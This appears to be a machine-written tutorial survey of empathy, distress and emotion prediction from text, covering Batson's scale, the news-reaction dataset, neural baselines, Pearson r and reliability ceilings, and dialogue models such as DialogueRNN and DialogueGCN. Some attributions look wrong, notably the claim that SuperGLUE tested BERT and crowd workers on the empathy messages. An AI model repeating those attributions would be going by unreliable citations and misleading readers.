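# Predicting empathy, distress and emotion from conversation text: neural baselines and their limits

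## What the models are asked to predict, and how success is measured

Empathy prediction is a natural language processing task in which a program reads something a person has written, such as a message to a friend or a line in an online chat, and returns a number for how much empathy the person felt or showed. In a closely related task, the program identifies the emotion in each line of a conversation. Researchers hope to use these programs to study how people support one another online and to help train counsellors. The field had no shared public data until *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories* (Buechel, Buffone and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of messages about news articles, each with the writer's own ratings of what they had felt.

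*A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) sorted 48 papers by how they described empathy and found that 28 gave no definition or only a vague one. A model trained on ratings learns to reproduce those ratings, whatever they measure, so its score means little unless the reader knows who gave the ratings and what they were asked.

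### One exchange and its scores

Suppose two strangers, Marta and Keith, have read a news report about a man who died after going back into a burning house for his daughter, who survived. They discuss it in an online chat. Marta writes, "I keep thinking about the girl. She'll grow up knowing he went back for her." Keith answers, "Awful. Somebody should be checking the smoke alarms in those old houses." This exchange is invented, but researchers collect every kind of score in the table below for real conversations.

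| Label | Who gives it | Scale | Marta | Keith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported empathy | The writer, after reading the article | 1 to 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Distress | The writer, after reading the article | 1 to 7 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Perceived empathy | The other person in the chat, when it is over | 1 to 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Observed empathy | Three outside annotators, for the line quoted | 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 1.33 |
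| Emotional intensity | Three outside annotators, for the line quoted | 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 2.0 |
| Emotional polarity | Three outside annotators, for the line quoted | positive, neutral, negative | negative | negative |

The story upset Keith more than it upset Marta, and he also felt a fair amount of compassion. But he typed a remark about smoke alarms, and both Marta and the annotators marked him down for it, though neither their scores nor the scores for his own feelings are mistaken.

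The labels also differ in the questions used to collect them. *Empathic Conversations* (Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2022) collected all of these labels for the same chats. Participants were asked whether the other person "had genuine empathy", annotators were asked how far the speaker seemed to step "into the shoes of the suffering victim", and the writers had rated their own feelings on a list of adjectives. Lahnala and colleagues distinguish emotional empathy, an observer's emotional reaction to someone, from cognitive empathy, the effort to work out what that person thinks and feels. The adjective ratings concern emotional empathy, while the annotators' question seems closer to cognitive empathy. This difference may help explain why the kinds of label correlate only weakly in these data.

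For intensity, annotators rated how strongly the speaker was feeling the emotions they expressed, from none to extremely strong. For polarity, they chose positive, neutral or negative. Several annotators rated each line and the dataset keeps their average, so scores can be fractions. For example, *ConText at WASSA 2024 Empathy and Personality Shared Task* (Pereira, Moniz and Carvalho, 2024) includes a line from a chat about a drought, "Do you think it is human caused?", with an empathy score of 1 and an intensity of 1.33.

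### Batson's scale

The self-report labels come from a questionnaire by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues that distinguishes two reactions to someone in need, personal distress and empathy. In *Distress and empathy* (1987), Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade reviewed evidence that the two motivate people differently. Personal distress is an unpleasant state of one's own, and it seems to motivate people to relieve it, which a reader might do by closing the page. Empathy in this sense is a feeling for the other person, and it seems to motivate people to reduce that person's need.

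The questionnaire has fourteen adjectives, and the reader rates how far each one applies, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Six measure empathy: warm, tender, sympathetic, softhearted, moved, compassionate. Eight measure distress: worried, upset, troubled, perturbed, grieved, disturbed, alarmed, distressed. Each score is the average rating for its group, so a reader who rates the empathy items 4, 5, 7, 5, 6 and 6 gets an empathy score of 33/6 = 5.5. Averaging assumes that the six items measure one thing. There is some doubt about this, because later analyses of the same six words found two clusters, one around sympathy and one around tenderness.

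Both scores measure a state, meaning what a person felt on reading one article. Trait empathy is how empathic someone tends to be across situations. Researchers usually measure it with the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which has 28 statements about oneself in four groups, each answered from 0 to 4 (Davis, 1980, *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*). A person high in trait empathy can still feel nothing about a given story. Most of the models discussed here predict states or impressions of single messages.

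Buechel and colleagues chose self-report because they regarded a stranger's guess about the writer's feelings as weak evidence. They accepted that each label would then rest on one person's reading of the scale on one day, with no other raters to average out the quirks. Lahnala and colleagues worry instead that people can feel upset or tender after reading something for reasons that have little to do with the person in the story. Psychologists who use Batson's scale in experiments often add controls, such as telling participants to imagine how that person feels, but crowd workers who read five news articles in a row get no such instruction.

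### From words to a number

A neural network works on numbers, so the program first turns each word into a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. It learns these vectors beforehand from a very large body of text, so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. For example, the vector for "sorrow" is close to the one for "grief" and far from the one for "invoice".

The program then has to combine the vectors of a whole message into one. The crudest way is to average them. This works better than one might expect, but it loses word order, so "not sad, just angry" and "not angry, just sad" have exactly the same average. Transformers, the later design behind today's language models, do better because each layer updates every word's vector with information from the other words, so the final vector for "sad" reflects the "not" in front of it. Pereira and colleagues, whose system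 is typical, then keep a single vector from the last layer to represent the whole input.

The last step, the regression output, is simple arithmetic. The program multiplies each number in that vector by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$\text{prediction} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b$$

If the vector had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 1 and a constant of 3, the prediction would be 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5.

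The program learns its weights through training. It predicts a score for a labelled message, squares the difference between the prediction and the label, and adjusts every weight slightly to make this squared error smaller. For example, if it predicts 4.5 for Marta, whose label is 5.5, the squared error is 1. It does this for every labelled message, then goes through them all again.

A couple of thousand labelled messages are far too few to learn English from, so researchers fine-tune a language model that has already learned from a huge quantity of unlabelled text. They attach the small regression output and train the whole model further on the labelled examples. Pereira and colleagues started from such models, chiefly RoBERTa. For the first pass through the data, they trained only the new output and left the language model unchanged. They then adjusted both, with smaller steps for the language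 model, presumably to preserve what it had already learned. Another method, which has since become common, is to give a large language model written instructions to score the text. This kind of LLM rater needs labelled data only to check its scores.

A network with millions of weights can nearly memorise its training examples, so its score on them is a poor measure of how well it predicts new ones. Researchers therefore divide the labelled data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set (also called a development set) to make choices such as when to stop training. Pereira and colleagues, for example, stopped once the validation error had not fallen for five passes. Researchers use the held-out test set only at the end, to score the model.

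A test set is needed as well as a validation set because choosing the best of several models on a validation set favours whichever one happened to suit that set. When Pereira and colleagues predicted perceived empathy from whole conversations, their best model reached a correlation of .34 on the validation data and .19 on the test data. The test result is the one to quote, whatever caused the gap. They suspected that the two sets differed, and also that their validation sets (the one supplied and a second that they split off from the training data) were too small to be representative.

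Researchers also need a baseline, a simple, documented model whose score they can compare with a new model's. If a complicated new model cannot beat one that averages word vectors, the added complexity has not improved the predictions.

### Pearson r, worked by hand

The usual score for these tasks is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. With predictions x and labels y, and a bar for the average of each,

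$$r=\frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Take five invented writers. Their labels average 4, and so do the predictions.

| Writer | Label y | Prediction x | y − 4 | x − 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4.5 | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 3.0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 3.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 4.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 6 | 5.0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

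The products add up to 2. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the labels and 2.5 for the predictions, and the square root of 10 × 2.5 is 5. So r = 2/5 = .40.

The model put four of the five writers in the right order but scored A much too high. Without A, r would be .98, which shows that a single case can change r a lot in a small set. Real test sets are larger, but often still smaller than one would like. With 100 messages, an r of .40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .22 to .55, and a difference of a few hundredths between two models may be due to chance.

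Adding 2 to every prediction also raises their average by 2, so the deviations in the table don't change and r is still .40. The average size of the error, however, doubles from 1 point to 2. Pearson r is not lowered by a constant error, or by predictions that cluster too tightly around the middle, as these do. This is fine for a researcher who wants to know which messages show more empathy than others, but a clinic that wants to flag everyone who scores below 3 can't rely on it, because a model with an excellent r could score every patient above 3.

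A correlation of .40 means that the predictions account for 16% of the variance in the labels, since .40 squared is .16. In the example, guessing the average, 4, for everybody gives squared errors that add up to 10. Using the best straight line from predictions to labels instead lowers that total to 8.4. The typical error shrinks by only about 8%.

Some people think it is too harsh to describe a correlation by the percentage of variance it explains. Schmidt and Hunter (1999) argue in *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*, using heritability as their example, that such percentages give a false impression of how much one thing matters to another, and that the unsquared correlation is more informative. With a correlation of 0.4, a message that the model places one standard deviation above the average has, on average, a label 0.4 standard deviations above it. Both descriptions are correct, but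 the percentage of variance is a better guide to what a model can tell you about one person, while the correlation is a better guide to what it can tell you about large groups.

### Agreement, reliability and the highest r one can hope for

If the labels themselves are shaky, no model can match them perfectly. One way to find out is to see whether annotators agree. Counting matches is misleading here. Suppose two annotators each mark 8 of 10 lines as negative and agree on 8 of the 10. That sounds good, but since both say "negative" so often, they would agree on 68% of lines by chance alone (.8 × .8 + .2 × .2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

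$$\kappa=\frac{.80-.68}{1-.68}\approx .38$$

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so ratings of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha does the same and also handles more than two annotators and missing ratings. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. Omitaomu and colleagues found an average alpha of .27 within conversations for observed empathy. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least .8, or .667 for tentative conclusions, though Omitaomu and colleagues quote the objection that no single threshold suits every kind of coding.

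Classical test theory treats any score as a true value plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation between scores that comes from true values. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) point out in *The reliability paradox* that, with the same amount of error, reliability drops when the people measured are more alike. If everyone in a dataset has read a sad story and nearly everyone is a bit sad, the dataset will look less reliable than a more varied one, even if the annotators are just as careful.

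Averaging ratings from several annotators helps because their errors partly cancel. If a single annotator's ratings have a reliability of .25, the average of three annotators' ratings has a reliability of .50 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

From reliability one can work out how far noise drags a correlation down. Schmidt and Hunter give the attenuation formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

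$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}_x\times\text{reliability}_y}$$

Suppose the labels are the three-annotator averages, with a reliability of .50. The model's predictions are also not perfectly reliable, because the same network trained twice from different random starting points gives slightly different answers. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of models that judge whether images look authentic, estimates this reliability by correlating the predictions of separately trained copies. If it is .98, the product of the two reliabilities is .49, and its square root is .70. A correlation that would be .80 without noise would then be observed as .80 × .70 = .56. A perfect correlation would be observed as .70, which is the ceiling, so a score of .56 is better than it looks when compared with 1.

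When several people have rated every item, *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling more directly, from how widely the ratings of each item scatter. It recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. On recordings of speech that people had rated for quality, one model correlated at .87 with the ratings, against a ceiling of .95. On the recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was .39 against a ceiling of .70. The raters were less consistent on these recordings, but the model also had plenty of room to improve.

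*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) computes both human performance and a ceiling for its own ratings. Human performance is how well a typical single rater matches the others, and the ceiling is how well an ideal, noise-free predictor would match the average rating. Because a single rater's ratings are noisy, a model can outperform the typical human and still be some way short of the ceiling.

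Schmidt and Hunter argue that researchers should correct every published r for noise and report the corrected value, because leaving the noise in biases the result. The correction can be large. For two laboratory tests of impulse control in Hedge and colleagues' work, it raised the correlation from .52 to .90. But the formula divides one estimate by others, so errors in all of them compound. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* simulated data with a true correlation of .80, and the corrected estimates ranged from .38 to an impossible 1.72. It seems safer to report the observed r alongside its noise ceiling.

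Only the writer can label self-reported empathy, so there is no second rater to compare against and Cumlin's method does not apply. Buechel and colleagues used split-half reliability instead. They divided the adjectives at random into two groups, averaged each participant's ratings within each group, correlated the two sets of averages, and repeated this 100 times. The result was .875 for empathy and .924 for distress, which would put the ceiling for a noise-free model at about .94 and .96.

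Those ceilings are probably too high. Schmidt and Hunter note that a questionnaire filled in once cannot reveal errors that last the whole sitting, such as a bad mood, because the mood shifts all the items together, so they still agree. For a temporary state, though, it is hard to say what counts as an error. If Keith has slept badly and feels less compassion than usual, his low score is an inaccurate measure of his normal reaction but an accurate one of what he felt that day.

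The formula also accounts only for noise in the scores. It assumes that whatever the label measures can be found in the text. That may not hold for Keith, who scored 5.5 out of 7 on the distress scale but wrote about smoke alarms.

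## The first baselines: reactions to news stories, 2018 to 2020

Until 2018, empathy models learned from the judgements of outside observers. Much of the work concerned motivational interviewing, a style of counselling common in addiction treatment. A trained rater listens to a session and scores the counsellor's empathy from 1 to 7. Rating a 20-minute recording can take 85 minutes, including the rater's training. In *Rate My Therapist*, Xiao, Imel and colleagues (2015) tried to automate the scoring. Software transcribed 200 sessions, and their model scored each thing the counsellor said by whether its words were more typical of high-empathy or low-empathy sessions. The predictions correlated at .65 with the raters' scores. This correlation probably overstates how well the model would do on a more typical mix of sessions, because most of these were in either a high group averaging 5.90 or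 a low group averaging 2.16, and telling the two groups apart is easier than ranking sessions in the middle.

Gibson, Malandrakis and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting therapist empathy in motivational interviews using language features*, reached a rank correlation of .61 on the same kind of session by adding psychological ratings of words to plain word sequences. The group then turned to neural networks. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Modeling Empathy in Addiction Counseling*, Gibson, Can and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to label what the speaker was doing in each turn, such as asking a question or reflecting the client's words back, and then built the model that predicts the session's empathy score on top of it. This worked better than training everything at once, presumably because they had only 345 session scores to learn from but many thousands of turns.

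Khanpour, Caragea and Biyani (2017), in *Identifying Empathetic Messages in Online Health Communities*, had two graduate students mark 2,107 individual sentences from a cancer survivors' forum as empathetic or not. A neural network that combined a design for short phrases with one for longer sequences scored 78.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses. A simpler model that counted words and their parts of speech scored 69.9.

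None of these researchers had asked the counsellor or the forum member what they felt, and Buechel and colleagues set out to do so.

### Collecting the messages

Two psychology undergraduates picked 418 articles from popular news sites that were likely to move a reader. They chose only bad news because most psychological theories of empathy concern reactions to need or suffering. Buechel and colleagues then recruited participants through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, and 403 people finished the survey for four dollars each. Participants first answered questions about their background, personality and trait empathy, then each read five randomly drawn articles. After each article, they rated the fourteen adjectives on Batson's scale and then wrote a message of 300 to 800 characters about the article, as if to a friend.

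Because participants wrote their messages just after rating how "compassionate" and "upset" they felt, they may well have used those words. That would make these messages easier to score than ones people write unprompted.

The researchers read every message and dropped 31 participants who had ignored the instructions, for instance by copying from the article. This left 1,860 messages from 372 people, with a median length of 84 words and punctuation marks. One writer felt sorry for a celebrity whose parents were divorcing and scored 4.8 for empathy and 3.1 for distress. Another wrote about the murder of two women abroad and scored 4.0 and 5.5. A third mocked the man who had smashed Donald Trump's star in Hollywood as a "dingus" and scored 1.0 and 1.3.

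Across all the messages, empathy and distress correlated at .451, so each accounts for about 20% of the variance in the other. Buechel and colleagues took this as evidence that the two scales measure different things. Tafreshi, De Clercq and colleagues (2021), in *WASSA 2021 Shared Task*, collected 805 more messages about the same articles from 161 new people. Split-half reliability remained high, at .872 for empathy and .928 for distress, almost exactly the original figures.

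### Three models

All three models used the same word vectors, which another group had trained on about 600 billion words of web text. Buechel and colleagues left these vectors unchanged during training and built separate models for empathy and distress.

The simplest was ridge regression. It applies the regression output described above to the average of a message's word vectors, and chooses the weights that minimise

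$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\alpha\sum_j w_j^2$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model with hundreds of weights, trained on little more than a thousand messages, would fit noise in the training data.

The second model, a feed-forward network, passes the same averaged vector through two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero. The network can therefore learn that a feature matters only in combination with another, or only above some level. It has about 110,000 trainable weights.

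The third was a convolutional neural network (CNN). It slides 300 small filters along the message, 100 each for single words, pairs and triples, without first averaging the words. At each position, the filter computes a weighted sum over the words it covers and again sets any negative result to zero.

A small example shows how a filter can detect word order. Suppose "not" has the vector (0, 1), "sad" has (1, 0) and "so" has (0, 0). A two-word filter has the weights (0, 1) for the first word and (1, 0) for the second, plus a constant of −1. It gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for "not sad", 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for "so sad", and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for "sad not", which the network changes to 0. Of the three, it responds only to "not sad". The network averages each filter's responses over the whole message, passes the 300 averages through a layer of 128 units, and outputs a score.

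Buechel and colleagues set aside a tenth of the messages for development and tested the models on the rest with 10-fold cross-validation. They split these messages into ten parts, trained each model on nine of them (about 1,500 messages) and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every part had been the test set once. The figures are averages of the ten correlations.

| Model | Input | Empathy, r | Distress, r |
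|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | averaged word vectors | .385 | .410 |
| Feed-forward network | averaged word vectors | .379 | .401 |
| CNN | word vectors in order | .404 | .444 |

The feed-forward network did no better than ridge regression, which isn't surprising given that it had 110,000 weights and 1,500 examples. The CNN's lead over both was significant at the 5% level, but the test assumes that the ten results are independent. Any two of the ten training sets share most of their messages, so the test overstates how certain the lead is.

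Random splits could have helped all three models. Each person wrote five messages, and Buechel and colleagues do not mention keeping them in the same part of the split, so a model may have trained on four messages by the person whose fifth it had to score. Xiao and colleagues had avoided this by holding out all of one counsellor's sessions at a time. The overlap between writers seems to have mattered little, however. Vettigli and Sorgente (2021), in *EmpNa at WASSA 2021*, trained a linear model on the same data, and it did slightly better on messages by new writers than in cross-validation.

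The articles are harder to rule out. The 1,860 messages respond to 418 articles, four or five per article on average, and the new writers read the same articles. Part of a model's performance could therefore come from recognising the story and learning how its other readers felt. A baseline that predicts the average score of the article's other readers for each message could measure this, but Buechel and colleagues do not report one.

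The researchers were optimistic about their baseline results. Early work on predicting emotion from text had reached correlations of about .3, and the best correlations roughly doubled over the next decade, partly because training sets grew. Results on the messages reacting to news stories improved more slowly, and the best entry in a 2021 competition averaged a correlation of .545.

### Does word order matter more for distress?

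The CNN beat ridge regression by .034 on distress but by only .019 on empathy. The CNN was the only model that could use word order, so Buechel and colleagues suggested that word order and phrasing matter more for predicting distress, while word choice alone is already fairly informative about empathy.

The first difficulty is that the CNN differs from the other models in more than its use of word order. A third of its filters look at one word at a time. Such a filter can respond to "murdered" and output zero for every ordinary word, whereas averaging the word vectors dilutes the effect of "murdered" with the other eighty-odd words. So the CNN might have done better only because it could pick out particular words. Training a version with only one-word filters would show whether this was the case, but Buechel and colleagues did not report one.

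Vettigli and Sorgente's results also count against the suggestion that vocabulary falls short for distress. Their linear model, using only weighted counts of words and short phrases, reached .390 for empathy and .424 for distress, a little below the CNN. They then added each message's average score on each of nine published word lists, most of which rate words as positive or negative. These averages ignore word order, yet the model's results rose to .460 and .512, with the larger gain for distress. The CNN had to learn from 1,500 messages which words signal bad news, and the lists supplied much of that information.

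Results from BERT, an early transformer from Google, give some support to the opposite view, that distress depends on phrasing, which transformers handle much better than the CNN does. *SuperGLUE* (2019), which presents a set of hard tests for language models, considered including the news-story messages and fine-tuned BERT on them. BERT reached .45 for empathy and .55 for distress, so its gain over the CNN was twice as large for distress as for empathy. But BERT also has far more knowledge of individual words, and the linear model with word lists had already made about two thirds of the same gain on distress. The data splits also differed, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

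*SuperGLUE* also tested how well crowd workers could guess the writers' ratings from the messages, after practice with feedback. The workers matched BERT on empathy, at .45, but reached only .35 on distress. People understand negation and sarcasm, so the lower distress score was not due to a failure to take in word order. The workers may have had too little practice to learn which kinds of message go with high ratings. Training people for this task proved hard, and the benchmark leaves it out because the model outscored them.

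On balance, Buechel and colleagues' view that empathy can be predicted largely from vocabulary holds up, since simple vocabulary models come close to more complex ones. Their view that vocabulary is less useful for predicting distress looks doubtful, since it seems at least as useful there, provided the model has enough information about the words.

### Scores for single words

If vocabulary is so predictive, it would be useful to know which words predict empathy and distress. In *Learning Word Ratings for Empathy and Distress from Document-Level User Responses*, Sedoc, Buechel and colleagues (2019) aimed to rate every word for both. Nobody had rated single words for empathy, and Batson's adjectives make a poor word list because people seldom write "perturbed" and often use "warm" to describe the weather. The researchers therefore had to derive the ratings from the scores of whole messages.

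The obvious method is to give each word the average score of the messages that contain it. If "healing" occurs in three messages with empathy scores of 5, 6 and 7, it gets a 6. But a word that occurs only once gets that message's score, however little the word had to do with the score. Two other established methods were variations on this idea. One first reduces the scores to high and low, and the other fits a ridge regression on how often each word occurs.

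Sedoc and colleagues proposed a fourth. They trained the feed-forward network from 2018 on whole messages as before, and then gave it the vector of a single word, as if that word were the entire message. The number that came out was the word's rating. For a purely linear model this is exactly right, because the score of an average is the average of the scores:

$$w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} v_i\Big)+b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\,(w\cdot v_i+b)$$

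Here the v's are the vectors of a message's n words. Each word's score, in brackets on the right, is its contribution to the message's score. For a network with hidden layers, the equation holds only roughly. A single word's vector is also more extreme than an average of eighty word vectors, so it falls outside the range of the network's training examples. Sedoc and colleagues rescaled the results to run from 1 to 7, so a rating of 6 means that a word is near the top of the list, not that people who use it feel empathy of 6.

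The method's main advantage is that it can rate a rare word based on the ratings of words with similar vectors. The final lexicon has 9,356 words, all from the messages.

| Word | Empathy | Distress |
|---|---|---|
| lukemia (misspelt) | 6.90 | 5.09 |
| lakota | 6.70 | 4.88 |
| healing | 6.60 | 4.90 |
| inhumane | 4.07 | 6.55 |
| mistreating | 4.85 | 6.31 |
| worrying | 1.10 | 3.93 |
| joke | 1.10 | 1.52 |
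| dunno | 1.31 | 1.05 |

Sedoc and colleagues also used an algorithm that groups words similar in both meaning and rating. The high-empathy groups included words for grief and wounds, and the high-distress groups included words for killing and abuse. Many of the low-empathy words were insults, including "moron", "buffoon" and "dingus", which appeared in the Hollywood message. Hedges such as "probably" and "maybe" had low distress ratings, as did misspelt contractions such as "doesnt", perhaps because people who weren't upset typed less carefully.

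Much of this vocabulary describes the story more than the writer. One high-empathy group consists mostly of American cities, such as Minneapolis and Detroit, and another mostly of surnames. Sedoc and colleagues estimated that names, dates, numbers and punctuation make up roughly 6% of the lexicon. They attributed the names to articles in which bad things had happened to those people and places. Such terms help with predictions for other messages about the same articles, but would be useless or misleading elsewhere.

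Typical words can mislead a model even on the same articles. Tafreshi and colleagues examined the worst errors of the best system in the 2021 competition. The system predicted an empathy score above 5 for one essay whose writer had rated their own empathy at 1. The essay's lack of sympathy was obvious to a human reader, but few of its words besides "whining" indicated it.

There were no human ratings of words for empathy to compare the lexicon with, so Sedoc and colleagues tested the method on other labels. They trained on 10,000 sentences rated for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how exciting) and dominance (how much in control), and compared the resulting word ratings with people's ratings of 13,915 single words. The neural method's ratings correlated with people's at .64, .45 and .50, while the best of the older methods reached .39, .22 and .14. This is good evidence that the method can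 recover word ratings from longer texts, at least when the labels describe the text itself. It is less clear whether it does equally well when the labels describe a writer's private feelings.

In a second test, they used the empathy lexicon to predict trait empathy in 2,405 Facebook users who had filled in an empathy questionnaire. They averaged the lexicon's ratings over all the words in each person's posts, some 1.8 million posts in total. These averages correlated with the questionnaire scores at .18, twice the correlation of the older methods, but explained only about 3% of the variance. The lexicon was built from people's momentary reactions to news stories but applied here to everyday posts and a lasting trait, so one can't tell which of the two changes lowered the correlation more.

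### The language of empathy and of compassion

Yaden, Giorgi and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Empathy and Compassion Using Computational Linguistic Analysis*, worked in the opposite direction, from people's traits to the words associated with them. They had 2,781 Facebook users fill in two scales and analysed about 2.4 million of their posts. They use "empathy" to mean catching other people's feelings, as in the item "Other people's sadness or upset is contagious for me," so it resembles Batson's personal distress. Their "compassion" means concern for others and imagining how they feel, and is close to what Batson, and later Buechel and colleagues, called empathy.

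The two scales correlated at .53, so Yaden and colleagues examined each while holding the other constant. Among people with equal compassion, those who caught others' feelings more easily used more words such as "I" and "my" (standardised coefficient .12), more words about sadness (.10) and more present-tense verbs (.10). Among people equally prone to catching feelings, the more compassionate used more positive words (.10), more words about other people (.10) and more religious words (.09). They also reported giving more to charity, while those more prone to catching feelings reported giving slightly less. This fits Batson's view that only concern for the other person motivates people to help.

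All these effects are small, and they appear only when the other scale is held constant. When Yaden and colleagues correlated 73 word categories with each scale separately, without this adjustment, the two lists of correlations were almost identical (r = .98). A model trained on posts to detect one of these traits would therefore mostly detect the other as well.

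## Reading a turn in its context: emotion and empathy in dialogue, 2019 to 2026

The messages about news stories were long enough to make sense alone, but turns in a conversation are often much shorter. Suppose Keith types, "Yeah, same here." If Marta has just written that she cried over the article, he is probably sad. If she has written that she is relieved the girl survived, he is probably relieved too, and if she has admitted to skimming it, he may feel nothing in particular. A model that reads only Keith's three words has to make the same prediction in all three cases.

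Most research on this problem has been on emotion recognition in conversation, the task of giving each turn one emotion from a fixed list. The task has produced many of the methods for feeding a whole conversation to a model, though it predicts emotion labels rather than empathy ratings.

### Two datasets and one score

Researchers compare most models on two datasets. One is IEMOCAP, a set of filmed scenes, some scripted and some improvised, that ten actors perform in pairs. *In-Context Examples Matter* (2025) reports that it has 153 conversations and 7,433 turns, with each turn labelled happy, sad, neutral, angry, excited or frustrated. Conversations average about 50 turns. Researchers usually test on 31 conversations between two actors who do not appear in the training data.

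The other dataset, MELD, comes from the sitcom *Friends* and has about 13,000 turns in 1,433 dialogues. The dialogues average under ten turns and often have more than two speakers. The labels are anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutral, sadness and surprise. In an earlier version of the data, five crowd workers labelled each line from the transcript. Their Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two annotators, was .34. For *MELD*, Poria, Hazarika and colleagues (2018) had three graduate students label every line again while watching the clip, and agreement rose to .43, about the same as IEMOCAP's .40. Poria and colleagues credit the video, though the change of annotators may also have helped. The majority label became the official one. All three students disagreed on 89 turns, such as "You know? Forget it!", which they labelled sadness, disgust and anger. Poria and colleagues dropped the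 dialogues that contained such turns.

Text-only models have difficulty with labels that depend on the video. For example, "This guy fell asleep!" is labeled anger because of the actor's face and raised voice, neither of which is in the transcript.

The usual score is weighted F1. For one emotion, precision P is the share of the model's predictions of that emotion that are right, and recall R is the share of turns with that emotion that the model finds. F1 combines them, and the weighted version averages over the emotions in proportion to n, the number of test turns each one has:

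$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad \text{weighted }F_1=\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\,F_{1,c}$$

MELD's test set has 2,610 turns, of which 1,256 are neutral and 50 are fear. A model that always answers "neutral" has a precision of .48 and a recall of 1 on that label, which gives an F1 of .65, and its F1 on every other label is zero. Its weighted F1 is 31 on the 100-point scale that these papers use. Its macro F1, which counts all emotions equally, is only 9.

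### A memory for each speaker

The simplest baseline is a CNN, much like the one for news stories, that reads one turn at a time. *DialogueRNN* (Majumder, Poria and colleagues, 2018) adds memory by keeping a vector for each person in the conversation and updating it whenever that person speaks. It updates the vectors with gated recurrent units (GRUs), small networks that combine an old vector with new input to produce a revised one. For each number in the vector, a GRU computes a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value to replace.

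Say the chat has three turns. Keith asks whether Marta has read the article about the fire, Marta answers that she cried, and Keith types "Yeah, same here." A CNN has already turned each turn into a vector u. When the model reaches turn t, spoken by person s, it computes

$$\alpha=\text{softmax}\big(u_t^{\top}W[g_1,\dots,g_{t-1}]\big),\qquad c_t=\sum_{i<t}\alpha_i\,g_i$$

$$q_{s,t}=\text{GRU}_P\big(q_{s,t-1},\;u_t\oplus c_t\big)$$

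$$e_t=\text{GRU}_E\big(e_{t-1},\;q_{s,t}\big)$$

$$g_t=\text{GRU}_G\big(g_{t-1},\;u_t\oplus q_{s,t-1}\big)$$

The symbol ⊕ joins two vectors end to end. The g's are the model's records of the conversation after each turn, and the top line weights them by their relevance to the current turn. The model scores the records of turns 1 and 2 against Keith's new turn, giving, say, 1.0 and 2.4. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, here .20 and .80, so the context vector c mostly reflects Marta's remark about crying. The second line updates Keith's own state, q, with his words and this context. The third line combines his state with the emotion vector from the previous turn, and a final layer converts the result, e, into a probability for each emotion. The last line adds a new record for use in later turns.

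The model does not update Marta's state while Keith is speaking. Majumder and colleagues also tried updating the listener's state from the listener's facial expression, but the score on IEMOCAP fell from 59.89 to 58.76. They reason that a listener's state affects no label until the listener speaks again, when the model looks back over the conversation anyway. Their best version reads the conversation both forwards and backwards, so it can use later turns to label earlier ones.

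The model was right on 69.2% of turns where the speaker's emotion was the same as in their previous turn, but on only 47.5% of turns where it had shifted. Part of its accuracy therefore comes from predicting that a speaker's emotion will stay the same. Emotion shifts are common in sitcom dialogue, with 1,003 in MELD's test set.

### Turns as a network

In a recurrent model, information from thirty turns ago passes through thirty updates and can be lost along the way. *DialogueGCN* (Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues, 2019) instead treats each turn as a node in a graph and links it directly to the ten turns before it, the ten after it and itself. The model computes each link's weight from how well the two turns match, and the weights of the links into a turn add up to 1.

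Each link also has a type, which depends on who spoke each of the two turns and which came first. With two speakers there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types. The model learns a separate matrix W for every type r, and computes a new vector for turn i from its neighbours j:

$$h_i=\sigma\Big(\alpha_{ii}\,W_0\,g_i+\sum_{r}\frac{1}{c_{i,r}}\;\sum_{j\text{ linked by }r}\alpha_{ij}\,W_r\,g_j\Big)$$

Here g is a turn's vector after an ordinary GRU has passed over the conversation, α is the weight of the link, c can be the number of neighbours of that type, and σ sets negative values to zero. The update for Keith's "Yeah, same here" multiplies the vector of Marta's remark by the matrix for "Marta, earlier, to Keith", and that of his own question by the matrix for "Keith, earlier, to Keith". The model can therefore learn that people tend to continue in their own mood but respond to someone else's. A second update,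 with one matrix for all types, lets information travel across two links.

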